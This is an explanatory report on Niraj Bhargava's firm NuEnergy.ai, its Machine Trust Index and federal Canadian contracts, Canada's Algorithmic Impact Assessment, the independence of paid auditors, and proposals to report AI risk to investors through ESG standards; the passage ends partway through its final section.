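# Niraj Bhargava on AI governance frameworks and measuring trust in AI

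## Niraj Bhargava, NuEnergy.ai and its federal clients

Niraj Bhargava is a Canadian entrepreneur and the co-founder and chief executive of NuEnergy.ai, an Ottawa company that helps organisations control the artificial intelligence they develop, buy or use. His central claim is that organisations cannot manage an AI system without measuring it. He made this claim in 2020 in *NuEnergy.ai leads on the Governance of AI*, an interview with the electronics trade magazine EP&T, and repeated it in 2024, when he told Communitech, a technology hub in Waterloo Region, "If you don't measure it you can't manage it". Bhargava adds to this old management saying the claim that organisations can measure trust in a machine.

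Bhargava mainly addresses boards of directors. He told EP&T that every organisation has a governing body accountable for its conduct, which must now govern machines as well as people, even if it delegates the daily work to senior managers. He applies this to government departments and companies, whether they build AI or only buy it. He also wants them to act early, because legislation tends to trail the technology and most companies wait for a crisis. He usually compares this to building a motorway. In the Ottawa Business Journal's *Techopia Live* interview, he credited Transport Canada, the federal transport department, with teaching his firm that nobody builds a superhighway and waits for the first accident before adding guardrails. By "guardrails" he means limits and checks that an organisation sets before it deploys an AI system. In IT World Canada's *Canadian firm, RCMP team to develop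 AI governance framework*, he conceded that they might not stop every accident.

### From smart grids to assessing AI

Bhargava studied systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo and earned an MBA from Ivey Business School in 1991. He has worked as a professor and a dean, and according to Carleton University, he joined the faculty of Queen's School of Business in 1998. Before joining Queen's, he ran Enerstat, the first company to sell an electronic programmable thermostat. He later co-founded Energate, which sold home energy management and smart-grid systems to utilities. *Niraj Bhargava*, OBJ's page of its coverage of him, also links him to Fluent.ai, a voice recognition start-up.

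Bhargava told EP&T that NuEnergy.ai had the skills to develop algorithms but chose to work only on governance. He explained the choice to VentureBeat in October 2023, saying that many companies that profess responsible AI are biased because they are "governing their own AI and marketing their own AI". A firm with no AI product of its own can act as an outside assessor without that conflict of interest, though it still depends on clients for payment.

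The best-supported founding date for NuEnergy.ai, the AI governance firm, is 2018, though sources disagree. The company gives that year in its press release *NuEnergy contracts as the third-party assessor of AI* (2024), and Bhargava told Communitech in 2024 that he and his colleagues had formed the company six years earlier. VentureBeat gives 2017, and Invest Ottawa, the city's economic development agency, gives 2015. *Niraj Bhargava*, his board member biography from The Royal, a hospital, says he previously ran an advisory business called The New Energy Group. The older dates may belong to that business, but this is a guess. Federal records list NuEnergy.ai's legal name as NewEnergy Community Inc., and federal funding for its AI work began in February 2019.

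### AI governance, drift and the federal questionnaire

AI governance means the policies, roles, checks and measurements by which an organisation controls how it develops, buys and uses AI. A single check before launch would not be enough because of model drift, the change in a model's performance after deployment as the data it receives diverges from its training data. A model trained on 2019 benefit claims to spot unusual ones would have received very different claims in 2020, even with its code unchanged. Communitech's *NuEnergy.ai pilots trust platform with RCMP* lists outdated data and inputs that lose their relevance among the causes of drift. Drift is the main reason Bhargava wants measurement to continue for as long as a system runs.

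The Canadian government already had its own measuring tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments must complete an AIA for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, of which questions about data account for 55 and questions about impact for 52, together more than half the total. The mitigation answers add up to at most 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these deducts 15% from its risk score, and one that earns less deducts nothing.

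Reaching that threshold can lower a system's level. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III of four. If the department has earned 62 mitigation points, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of the decision | Outside experts | Staff training | Special approval |
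|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board |

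The numbers of experts come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The columns on effects, training and approval follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That text let systems at Levels I and II decide without direct human involvement but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* noted that the Treasury Board updated the directive in the summer of 2025, and the newsletter The Button reports that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. In the tool's May 2026 instructions, human involvement still increases with the level.

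Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, first at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the final version. They are instructed to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which is odd for a risk assessment. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it also means that unknown risks are scored as low. Expert reviewers check the answers and should catch some of these errors, but systems rated Level I are not reviewed.

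The directive's scope matters as much as the scoring. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive doesn't cover a chatbot that directs members of the public to government websites, but it does cover one that officers use to recommend a course of action. It also covers pilots whose outputs feed into decisions about real clients. Pure research and the Canada Revenue Agency are exempt.

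NuEnergy.ai sells federal departments its Machine Trust Platform, software that assesses and monitors AI systems against a client's rules and outside standards. The platform includes the AIA, a questionnaire the departments must complete anyway, and adds other measurements and monitoring after launch.

### Federal money, pilots and contracts

The federal government helped fund NuEnergy.ai's product before buying it. National Research Council Canada's *Developing the Machine Trust Index product* records a contribution of $118,880 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) for February 2019 to January 2020 to develop the company's method for turning measurements into a trust score. In March 2019, the company announced in *NuEnergy launches revolutionary methodology to build Trust across AI applications* that it had qualified for the AI Source List, which let it bid for federal AI work.

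Transport Canada was one of NuEnergy.ai's first customers. In the 2020 interview, Bhargava said the firm had recently taught more than 50 of the department's senior leaders why AI needs governance and how to draw up an ethical roadmap. He didn't give the price or say what the department changed afterwards, so the course is evidence of little beyond demand for the teaching. National Research Council Canada's *AI Governance Training for SME* records a later contribution of $38,324 for a similar course aimed at small and medium-sized firms.

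The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, then became the first official user of the Machine Trust Platform. It tested the software under Innovative Solutions Canada, a programme in which the government acts as first customer for new Canadian products. IT World Canada reported that the plan was to educate executives, write a governance framework with them and only then configure the full platform. Twenty Canadian organisations already used parts of the software, but applying some of the tools to a particular dataset or model still took custom work.

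The launch took place in the second half of 2021, because Communitech's report refers to a World Health Organization paper from "this past June", and that paper appeared in June 2021. In an undated Ottawa Business Journal interview, Bhargava says the launch was "last month", so he was speaking around late 2021.

By August 2022 the company also had pilots with the RCMP, with the industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) and with Public Services and Procurement Canada, which buys on behalf of other departments and wanted guardrails for its AI purchases. The research council contributed another $275,250 that year to automate the recommendations that clients receive, according to National Research Council Canada's *AI Governance Algorithms Development for Oversight*. In December 2022 the company announced a second year of RCMP testing in *RCMP extends contract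 with NuEnergy.ai's Machine Trust Platform* (2022). Paul Boudreau, the RCMP's executive director of technical operations, welcomed the chance to learn more about the platform and "its potential" to support the force's process for adopting new technology. His wording suggests that the RCMP was still evaluating the product. The renewal shows that the RCMP wanted to continue testing, but the announcement gives no results from the first year and doesn't mention any system that the police rejected or corrected because of a score.

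Communitech's *Managing AI risk* reported that in 2023 the company completed the testing programme and entered a scheme that lets departments and Crown corporations buy its software directly. *Inside the black box reshaping Canada's benefits system*, an investigation by the Canadian news outlet Ricochet, reported that slides for Bhargava's talk to the York Regional Police board in November 2025 described the software as "Government of Canada approved". The government did approve the software for purchase, but that approval is not a published finding that the trust scores are accurate. Ricochet puts federal spending on the pilots between 2019 and 2022 at more than $2.4 million.

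The largest contract came from Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), the department responsible for old age pensions and employment insurance, which was replacing the computer systems behind those benefits. The official CanadaBuys record, *NuEnergy.ai Machine Trust Platform*, gives a start date of 8 April 2024 and an initial value of $1.2 million, which rose to $3,319,375 with amendments, one of which extended the contract to 8 June 2025. Ricochet reports that the contract was signed on 3 May 2024 with an initial value of $1.3 million, but the official figures are safer to use. The CanadaBuys record lists 20 employees for NuEnergy.ai, so the contract was very large for a company of its size.

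In a June 2024 release, the company promised online courses, quicker ways to update policy, guardrails for particular AI systems and continuous monitoring with a dashboard. It also said that ESDC would "test out" the platform, so even this contract was partly a trial. A department spokesperson later told Ricochet that the software had assessed "knowledge retrieval" tools, meaning chatbots that answer questions about benefit rules. Little else is public. When Ricochet requested the documents under access to information law, ESDC withheld 232 of 251 pages in full to protect the company's commercial interests. It released the title page of the first-year report and parts of the appendix, but declined to release the software's assessments.

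Renée Sieber, who studies government use of AI at McGill University, told Ricochet that consultants often copy an existing framework, which should not cost this much, and worried that the platform would become a box to tick before deployment. Her point about cost is hard to settle because the contract also covered software, teaching and monitoring, and outsiders cannot see how the money was divided. Ana Brandusescu, a doctoral researcher who works with Sieber, objected that under such secrecy "governance becomes a trade secret". This objection is stronger, since Bhargava himself told EP&T in 2020 that consumers could trust his firm's work because its measurements were transparent and auditable. ESDC decided to withhold the information, but the result is that benefit claimants cannot check any of the scores.

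The assessments still have some value, and the need for them is clear. The Canada Revenue Agency spent $18 million on a tax chatbot that, according to the Auditor General, gave wrong or incomplete answers most of the time. The official questionnaire also leaves gaps. Ricochet counted at least 17 AI tools in use or development at ESDC, and six of them had a public AIA. The Treasury Board replied that only tools with a direct impact on clients' rights, privileges or interests need one. Its own scope guide reads more broadly and counts a system that merely "provides information to an officer" during a decision as partial automation. A chatbot that explains insurance rules to the person deciding a claim could well fit that description.

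In December 2024 NuEnergy.ai announced a project with York Regional Police, north of Toronto, to train staff, review the force's inventory of AI and help write its AI policy. That winter National Research Council Canada gave the company $75,000 towards monitoring how employees use generative AI, according to the council's *Data Security and Generative AI Guardrails*. Since May 2025 Bhargava has been founding chair of Canada's Voice for AI Sovereignty, a non-profit that brings Canadian companies and researchers together to build up the country's AI industry.

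### Mardi Witzel and the authors' commercial interest

Bhargava wrote his policy work for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, with Mardi Witzel, who has spent 20 years in the governance of non-profit boards. *AI-Related Risk* (2023), their paper on reporting AI risk to investors, describes Witzel as an associate of NuEnergy.ai and a board member of PolyML, a private machine learning company. Both authors are therefore attached to a firm that sells what they recommend. They advise organisations to educate their boards, adopt a governance framework and measure their AI, and NuEnergy.ai charges for courses, frameworks and measurement software. Since October 2023 it has also offered companies independent reviews of their AI codes of conduct (*NuEnergy.ai announces Independent Review Service of AI Codes of Conduct*, 2023).

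The authors disclose their positions, and having an interest doesn't make them wrong. But most of the favourable evidence about the platform comes from the company's own announcements and interviews with its chief executive, so it warrants the same caution as any vendor's account of its own product.

The interest also affects how far NuEnergy.ai can be called "independent". The firm is independent of the companies whose AI it assesses, but not of the client that pays for the assessment. The client also helps set the criteria. Bhargava told OBJ that the firm configures its platform to each client's own definition of responsible AI. Under the directive, a department may hire a private vendor as an expert reviewer, but the Government of Canada lists "remuneration in exchange for the review" among the possible conflicts of interest that a reviewer must disclose and the department must deal with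 before they sign an agreement.

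## Setting up a governance framework and scoring an AI system's trustworthiness

Bhargava's procedure starts with the board of directors and ends with software that monitors individual AI systems. In between, the organisation educates its leaders, writes a governance framework, turns the framework into questions about each system and configures the software to answer them.

### Accountable boards and educated leaders

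Bhargava told VentureBeat, "Governance belongs at the board level." In his OBJ *Techopia Live* interview, *Determining the Trustworthiness of AI Technology*, he said that companies discuss AI as a matter of fiduciary responsibility (directors' duty to act in the company's interests). Worries about reputation, media attention and new laws usually drive that discussion. He thought governments were further ahead because they were more concerned about public trust.

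In the United States, directors may be personally liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight under the Caremark doctrine, which comes from the Delaware courts. Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, apply the doctrine to AI, particularly where it poses a mission-critical risk to the business. The doctrine supports Bhargava's advice, but plaintiffs rarely win such cases, and it doesn't bind boards in Canada, his own country.

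Another practical reason to start with the board is that it can stop a system that the managers responsible for it want to keep. But directors meet only a few times a year, and few of them could follow a technical test report. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook* (2026), a guide for boards from an American non-profit, gives directors the narrower job of overseeing how management identifies, reduces and reports AI risks. Directors still need to know enough to question what management tells them, so Bhargava puts education next.

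*AI-Related Risk*, his paper with Mardi Witzel, sets a modest standard for this education. Managers can skip the technical details, but they should know what types of AI their organisation uses, what it uses them for, what risk each use carries and how the organisation manages that risk. This requires an inventory, and an organisation without one will struggle with every later step. NuEnergy.ai runs courses for boards, technology firms and government departments, and Bhargava speaks to boards himself, as he did to the York Regional Police board in 2025.

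### Turning values into trust questions

A governance framework is an organisation's written statement of its AI principles, who is accountable for them and how they are checked. Bhargava told OBJ that his firm writes it with the client, drawing on the client's values, its compliance requirements and, most importantly, what the client's customers or "key stakeholders" consider trustworthy. This order of priority is sensible, but somebody has to decide which stakeholders are key, and a benefits department, for example, could consult its own staff without asking any claimants.

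Witzel and Bhargava think writing principles is easier than putting them into practice. Many companies and government departments, they say, now have ethical AI principles but have trouble turning them into procedures, though they admit their evidence is anecdotal. Bhargava's solution is for the client to write what he calls trust questions for each model. "Fairness", for instance, is too vague to test, so a benefits department might ask whether a fraud-detection model wrongly flags older claimants more often than younger ones. An analyst can answer that question with a number.

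Two outside standards can help to fill gaps in a home-made framework:

- The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, and is voluntary. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. In its playbook for the framework, NIST also asks organisations to record which risks they will not measure, and why.
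- ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. They cover leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and they include internal audits.

NIST's request for a record of unmeasured risks is especially useful here, because a client that writes its own trust questions can leave out an awkward one. ISO 42001 is a management standard that adds discipline about roles and records. A company could meet it and still run a biased model, so the model itself still needs testing.

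### Configuring the platform and monitoring

NuEnergy.ai then configures its Machine Trust Platform (MTP), the assessment software that its federal clients tested. The set-up depends on the trust questions, how much harm the system could do and how far along its development is. Bhargava told OBJ that some clients were still cleaning their data while others had models already in use and drifting. The platform brings together other developers' tools for measuring bias, privacy and transparency and shows the results on a dashboard. It also includes the federal questionnaire and Canada's guidelines on generative AI.

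In his example, a client uses the software to examine the ages, genders and ethnicities of the people in the training data and measure any bias. The client then decides "from a governance point of view whether that's acceptable".

After launch, the platform tracks the system's score and places it in a red, yellow or green zone. NuEnergy.ai and the client decide together what is acceptable, and NuEnergy.ai recommends a correction for a system in the red zone. Communitech gives the example of adding training data to address historical bias about gender or race. This can help when a group barely appears in the data. It helps much less when the records reflect past discrimination, because more records of the same kind would contain the same bias.

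Models drift, so monitoring has to continue for as long as they are in use. Some models need regular retraining, according to *AI-Related Risk*. Each retrained version needs a new assessment because the old score applies only to the previous version.

### How the Machine Trust Index works

The Machine Trust Index (MTI) is NuEnergy.ai's patented method for combining measurements of an AI system into a score from 0 to 100. Harry Major, the company's vice-president of software, said in *NuEnergy.ai secures patent for its Machine Trust Index* (2023) that the firm had focused on measures that let a "non-technical oversight team" make informed decisions. The index is therefore Bhargava's way of fixing the weakness of board accountability, which is that directors can't read the engineers' reports.

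The parameters have varied. In 2019 the company listed bias, privacy, transparency and ethics, according to *NuEnergy launches revolutionary methodology to build Trust across AI applications*. In 2023 VentureBeat listed privacy, fairness, bias, security "and more", with extra parameters for fields such as healthcare and transport. Security is much easier to measure than ethics, for example, because a tester can count successful attacks, whereas ethics has no obvious unit.

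Customising the index makes sense because the importance of each factor can depend on what the system is used for. In a 2021 proposal on how people come to trust AI, NIST listed nine factors and compared a program that picks music with one that helps to diagnose cancer. The two might score the same on all nine, yet users could weigh the factors differently because a wrong diagnosis matters far more than a bad song. However, customising means that scores are no longer comparable between organisations. A board can compare a system with its own earlier score if the parameters and weights have stayed the same, but it shouldn't conclude that a system scoring 80 is more trustworthy than another organisation's system scoring 75.

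Many organisations buy "black box" AI, whose code and training data they cannot inspect. NuEnergy.ai tests these systems by generating data, feeding it to the model and studying the outputs. Bhargava has not explained publicly how the firm generates the data, but a rival product called Certifai, which produces its own "AI Trust Index", illustrates the general approach. AIwire (2019) reported that Certifai runs slightly altered versions of a dataset through a model hundreds of thousands of times, sometimes millions, to find the point at which the model's behaviour becomes biased. A run took from six hours to tens of hours.

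Suppose a tester submits two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the model approves one and rejects the other, the tester has found evidence of bias without seeing any code. This kind of test works well for fairness, but it can't show whether the developer collected the training data lawfully, which matters for privacy. The results also depend on how closely the invented cases resemble real ones.

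The abstract of the patent *Methods and systems for the measurement of relative trustworthiness* (Bhargava, Speckeen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that evaluates an AI process by both automated and manual means, and that can automatically evaluate and modify its own criteria. The abstract gives no formula for combining the results. Automatic changes to the criteria could keep an assessment up to date, but they complicate monitoring. If a score falls from 78 to 71, the board needs to know whether the model got worse or the criteria became stricter.

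The US patent office granted the patent, number 11,748,667, on 5 September 2023. Bhargava called it "a recognition of the necessity of research", which is fair, but examiners check whether an invention is new and non-obvious, not whether its scores are right.

Neither the company's announcement of the patent nor VentureBeat's report on it cites a test that validates the index. Researchers could test the index by having two teams score the same system separately, or by planting a known bias in a model to see whether its score falls. A longer study could follow many systems after launch to see whether those with low scores cause more errors and complaints. Without published results of this kind, an MTI score is better read as a structured opinion than as a measurement.

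### A worked example

The numbers and the averaging rule in this example are invented, and NuEnergy.ai's own calculation may differ. Suppose an AI system scores 90 for privacy, 85 for security, 70 for transparency and 40 for fairness, and the client has set a pass mark of 70. With equal weights, the overall score is the plain average:

(90 + 85 + 70 + 40) ÷ 4 = 71.25

The system passes despite its poor result for fairness. Now suppose the client cares twice as much about fairness as about anything else, and gives it a weight of 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others:

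(0.2 × 90) + (0.2 × 85) + (0.2 × 70) + (0.4 × 40) = 65

The same system now fails, although nothing about it has changed. A much smaller adjustment would also make it fail. If the other three parameters share the remaining weight equally, raising the weight on fairness from 0.25 to just above 0.28 is enough. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result in a close case.

A minimum score for each parameter would deal with the hidden failure directly:

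| Rule | Overall score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.25 | Pass |
| Double weight on fairness | 65 | Fail |
| Equal weights and at least 50 on every parameter | 71.25 | Fail, because fairness is 40 |

Without a minimum score for each parameter, high scores on some can offset a very low score on another. A system with 95 for privacy, 95 for security, 90 for transparency and zero for fairness would average 70 and pass. Minimum scores also carry a risk, since a small measurement error could push a sound system from 51 to 49, and every extra parameter adds another chance of this happening. That risk seems worth accepting when the system affects someone's pension. At the least, a board should see the separate scores beside the total and ask who chose the weights.

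### Disagreement about what "trustworthy" means

Researchers don't agree on what an index like this should measure, which is a deeper problem than its weights, since those can be adjusted. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* presents a rival score built on fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. It has no separate heading for privacy, which appears in every version of NuEnergy.ai's list. A system could therefore do well on one index and badly on the other without either assessor making a mistake.

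*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that better engineering won't settle the question of trust. It distinguishes four views of trust: as something to measure, as a relationship and social contract, as a question of power, and as everyday practical checking. Bhargava's index treats trust as something to measure. His framework also allows for trust as a relationship, since it takes into account what stakeholders consider trustworthy. It fits the view of trust as a question of power least well, because a person who objects to the police using facial recognition at all won't be reassured by a high score for accuracy and privacy.

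Some critics reject the idea of trusting machines altogether. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE, who said that trust "is not a property of machines" and described it as the way institutions and societies deal with uncertainty. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further, according to *What Is the Relationship between Trust and AI?*, another CIGI paper. She argues that nobody can really trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises, and people and software are not peers.

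Bhargava could answer Bryson by renaming his score a "reliability index", but the practical part of the objection would remain. If trust should be placed in the people who build and run a system, a claimant needs to know whether the department will admit and correct its mistakes, and tests of the model alone can't show that.

Measurement can still be useful despite these problems. In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) criticise the alternatives too: ethical guidelines don't quantify trustworthiness, technical tools miss the wider context, and self-assessment is subjective. NuEnergy.ai's combination of tests, questionnaires and human judgement is a reasonable response to those complaints, but some subjectivity remains because the client writes the questions and helps to set the pass mark.

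### Who should pay the assessor?

Bhargava told Communitech that independent assessments are "key for building trust in AI", and repeated former British prime minister Rishi Sunak's line that AI firms can't be left to "mark their own homework". It is harder to settle whether an assessor is independent enough when the client hires and pays them.

Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, criticised Canada's proposed AI law because it would have let a company audit itself or hire an auditor of its choice. They wrote that research had shown audits to be very poor when the audited firm selects and pays the auditor. As evidence, they described a two-year study of environmental audits in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool.

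Their description matches an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). This was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

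The researchers studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly moved half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory.
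- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these repeat readings showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to file a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference held when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each. The incentives therefore seem to explain the improvement better than differences in the auditors' honesty. The factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

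This is strong evidence that a paying client can corrupt an audit, but it doesn't show that payment alone caused the problem. The researchers introduced the four changes as one package and say they cannot separate the effects experimentally. Tessono and colleagues mention only the change in who paid, which makes the finding look simpler than it is. The repeat readings may have mattered just as much. Gujarat's existing rules against cheating, including a three-year limit on auditing the same factory and the threat of losing certification, hadn't worked.

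NuEnergy.ai's clients may have better motives than Gujarat's factories, which had to buy an audit and wanted to pass. A department that voluntarily tests its own chatbot may want to find the faults. But once a score helps a manager win approval for a project or a supplier win a contract, the client has a reason to prefer a generous assessor, and a small assessor with one very large contract has a reason to be generous. There is no evidence that NuEnergy.ai has ever inflated a score.

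Witzel has used the same reasoning against the government. Tessono and colleagues quote her as doubting that a ministry that funds the AI industry could enforce the law against it impartially. If that funding compromises a regulator, an assessor should be at least as worried about being paid by a client.

A second technician in Gujarat could check a pollution reading by returning to the same chimney and measuring the same pollutant, but nobody can check a trust score that way unless the assessor discloses the questions, weights and test data. Employment and Social Development Canada withheld the software's assessments of the department's own tools.

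Recent work on AI assurance, the independent testing and checking of AI systems, offers some ways to change who pays. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues for using auditing, insurance, procurement and investors' due diligence to supplement regulation. Insurance looks the most promising of these for honest scoring, because an insurer that has to pay for an AI system's mistakes loses money when an assessor scores the system too highly.

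*AI for All Needs Assurance for All* (Abaniwonda, 2026) proposes a public service instead. Abaniwonda, who runs the company Wonda Designs, points out that small businesses and clinics can't build their own testing teams as banks can, and that the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds research but doesn't test products for buyers. The service would offer shared testing for most systems, formal checks against standards for riskier ones and mathematical verification for the most critical. It would resemble Gujarat's central pool if public money covered the cost, but it has no budget and hasn't been trialled.

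NuEnergy.ai's clients could adopt one part of the Gujarat design now by hiring a second assessor to rescore a random fifth of their systems, without telling the first assessor which ones.

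## Reporting AI risk to investors through ESG standards

Organisations that pay for a trust score usually keep it internal. In August 2023, Witzel and Bhargava proposed that companies should also tell investors how they manage AI. *AI-Related Risk*, their paper for CIGI, recommends doing this through ESG reporting, in which companies publish environmental, social and governance information alongside their financial accounts. Such reporting would create demand for the measurements that their firm sells.

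### Why use ESG reporting?

Witzel and Bhargava argue that sustainability reporting had the same trouble as AI governance in turning principles into practice, and was a little further ahead in solving it. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, for example, recommended that companies report their emissions and also explain who oversees climate risk, how it affects strategy, how they manage it and what targets they have set. A company that has to report which committee oversees a risk must first assign that risk to one. Witzel and Bhargava hope the same pressure will work for AI, and that chief financial officers will eventually run controls for it.

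In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards more than 140 countries use, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which would write one global set of sustainability standards for investors. The authors wanted its standards to cover AI from the start.

They also argue that AI could be among a firm's most valuable intangible assets, and that conventional accounts show little about how well the firm governs it. By one estimate they cite, intangible assets such as patents, reputation and skilled staff made up 17% of the market value of the S&P 500 (500 large American firms) in 1975 and 84% in 2015. The estimate doesn't show how much of that value comes from AI. They admit that the quality of existing sustainability reports varies considerably, so a good reporting structure doesn't guarantee useful reports.

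### What sets AI risk apart

The paper identifies four features of AI risk:

- Speed and scale: a faulty model can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.
- Empowerment: AI strengthens whoever has access to it and encourages them to automate more decisions.
- The AI life cycle: the risks change between collecting data, designing a model, deploying it and retiring it, and models drift after launch.
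- Ethics: organisations must make AI fair, explainable, accurate, secure and respectful of privacy, which involves staff well beyond the technical team.

The life cycle is the most convincing of these. Ordinary software can also spread an error quickly, and a spreadsheet can empower its owner, but neither becomes less accurate just because its users' behaviour changes. The authors also write that the dynamic nature of machine-learning models is what really distinguishes their risk. Ethics is closer to a list of things organisations want from AI than a separate cause of risk.

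### Financial materiality and three kinds of disclosure

Witzel and Bhargava chose financial materiality, the test the ISSB uses, to decide what companies should report. Under this test, information is material if omitting, obscuring or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence investors' decisions. The alternative, double materiality, also counts a company's effects on society and the environment, whether or not they affect its finances.

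The authors doubt that the mere presence of AI is material. They expect it to become material above some threshold, but they don't say where that threshold lies. Above it, they think three kinds of information may be material. The first is the company's overall AI strategy, policies and processes. The second is the same information about particular uses, because a business unit may run a system that head office knows little about. The third is measurements of performance at both levels, which should cover fairness and explainability as well as accuracy. A number such as the Machine Trust Index could be one of these measurements.

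### The gap in the software standard

The ISSB took over the SASB standards, which set out what companies in each of 77 industries should disclose. The paper focuses most on software and IT services, the industry that overlaps most with AI. Under the 2018 version, a software company reports its data breaches, the number of users affected, its losses from privacy lawsuits and the number of requests for user data from police and other agencies. The standard doesn't cover whether the company's models are fair, explainable or accurate, so a company could follow it without disclosing that its hiring tool rejects qualified women.

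The gap is real, but the paper shows it in detail for only one industry. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a report from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, gives the claim some wider support. It found existing indicators for matters such as training and working conditions, but critical gaps in measuring the risks and opportunities of AI at work.

The eight recommendations, addressed mainly to the ISSB's working groups, have three purposes:

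- Bringing AI into the standards. The ISSB should include AI risks in its global baseline (recommendation 1) and consult stakeholders on a definition of AI (3).
- Fitting the disclosure to the company. Each company should publish a statement of context saying whether it develops, buys or hosts AI, and for whom (4). This statement should influence what it has to disclose (5), and tiers or thresholds should spare companies that use only low-risk AI (6).
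- Writing the questions. The ISSB should combine general and industry-specific disclosures (2), adapt its general draft to AI (7) and check whether the SASB standards cover the rest (8).

The statement of context, which could borrow from ISO 42001, is the most useful proposal. A developer should be able to explain its choice of training data, while a company that bought a finished product may not know what data was used. The paper also considers a separate SASB industry for intensive AI developers, but leaves that for further research.

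### A manufacturer answers the questions

The authors warn against assuming that AI is material for a bank but not for a manufacturer. A manufacturer might use AI in its robots and to screen résumés. The appendix to their paper lists sample questions in the ISSB's four areas, and the table below applies some of them to such a company. The company, its answers and all the figures are invented.

| Area | Question, in brief | Robots | Résumé screening |
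|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who oversees AI risk, and to whom do they delegate it? | The board's risk committee, through the plant manager | The same committee, through the head of personnel |
| Strategy | How could the risk affect the company's finances? | A failure could stop the plant for two days and cost $3 million | Discrimination claims could cost $200,000 |
| Risk management | Is AI part of the company's overall risk process? | Yes, with daily safety checks | No, the company relies on the supplier's yearly report |
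| Metrics and targets | What does the company measure, and has a third party validated it? | 3 unplanned stops per 1,000 hours against a target of 2, validated by an engineering firm | Women's shortlisting rate is 0.67 of men's against a target of 0.8, with no outside validation |

In its statement of context, the company would say that it buys AI for its own use and doesn't develop any. Under the proposal, companies with high-impact AI would disclose more, and a tool that helps decide who gets a job could qualify as high-impact. The company might therefore need to give fuller disclosure even though it has only two systems, so the number of systems would be a poor basis for setting the tiers.

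Answering the questions would help the company even if no investor read the answers, because the risk committee would learn that nobody there checks the screening tool and that its results miss the target.

### Did Bard's error show that AI risk is material?

The authors' main evidence that AI-related risk is material is the 9% fall in Google's shares in one day in February 2023, after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error. The fall wiped out about US$100 billion of market value. The authors call this "the literal embodiment of the materiality of AI-related risk".

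The fall shows that investors cared about Google's position in AI, but its cause is less clear. Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the day before, so investors may have feared that Google would lose searches to Microsoft and taken the error as a sign that Google was behind. That AI risk is mostly competitive, and better oversight of fairness or model drift wouldn't have removed it.

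An event can also move a share price without revealing anything the company should have disclosed. The proposal needs evidence that investors value a company differently when they learn how it governs AI. A researcher could compare share prices after many AI failures, allow for movements in the wider market, and check whether companies with better disclosures lost less. The paper's description of Bard as "just one isolated example" is fairer than its "literal embodiment" line.

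Some professional investors shared this worry. Marcel Stotzel, a portfolio manager at Fidelity International, warned of an "AI blowback" in InvestmentNews' *ESG investors concerned about 'AI blowback'* (2023) and said that a single incident could have a significant impact. His warning is a forecast, not a measured loss.

### Harms that never reach the accounts

If the manufacturer makes an annual profit of $40 million, the robot failure would cost 7.5% of that, which investors would probably want to know about. The discrimination claims would cost 0.5%, which many investors would ignore.

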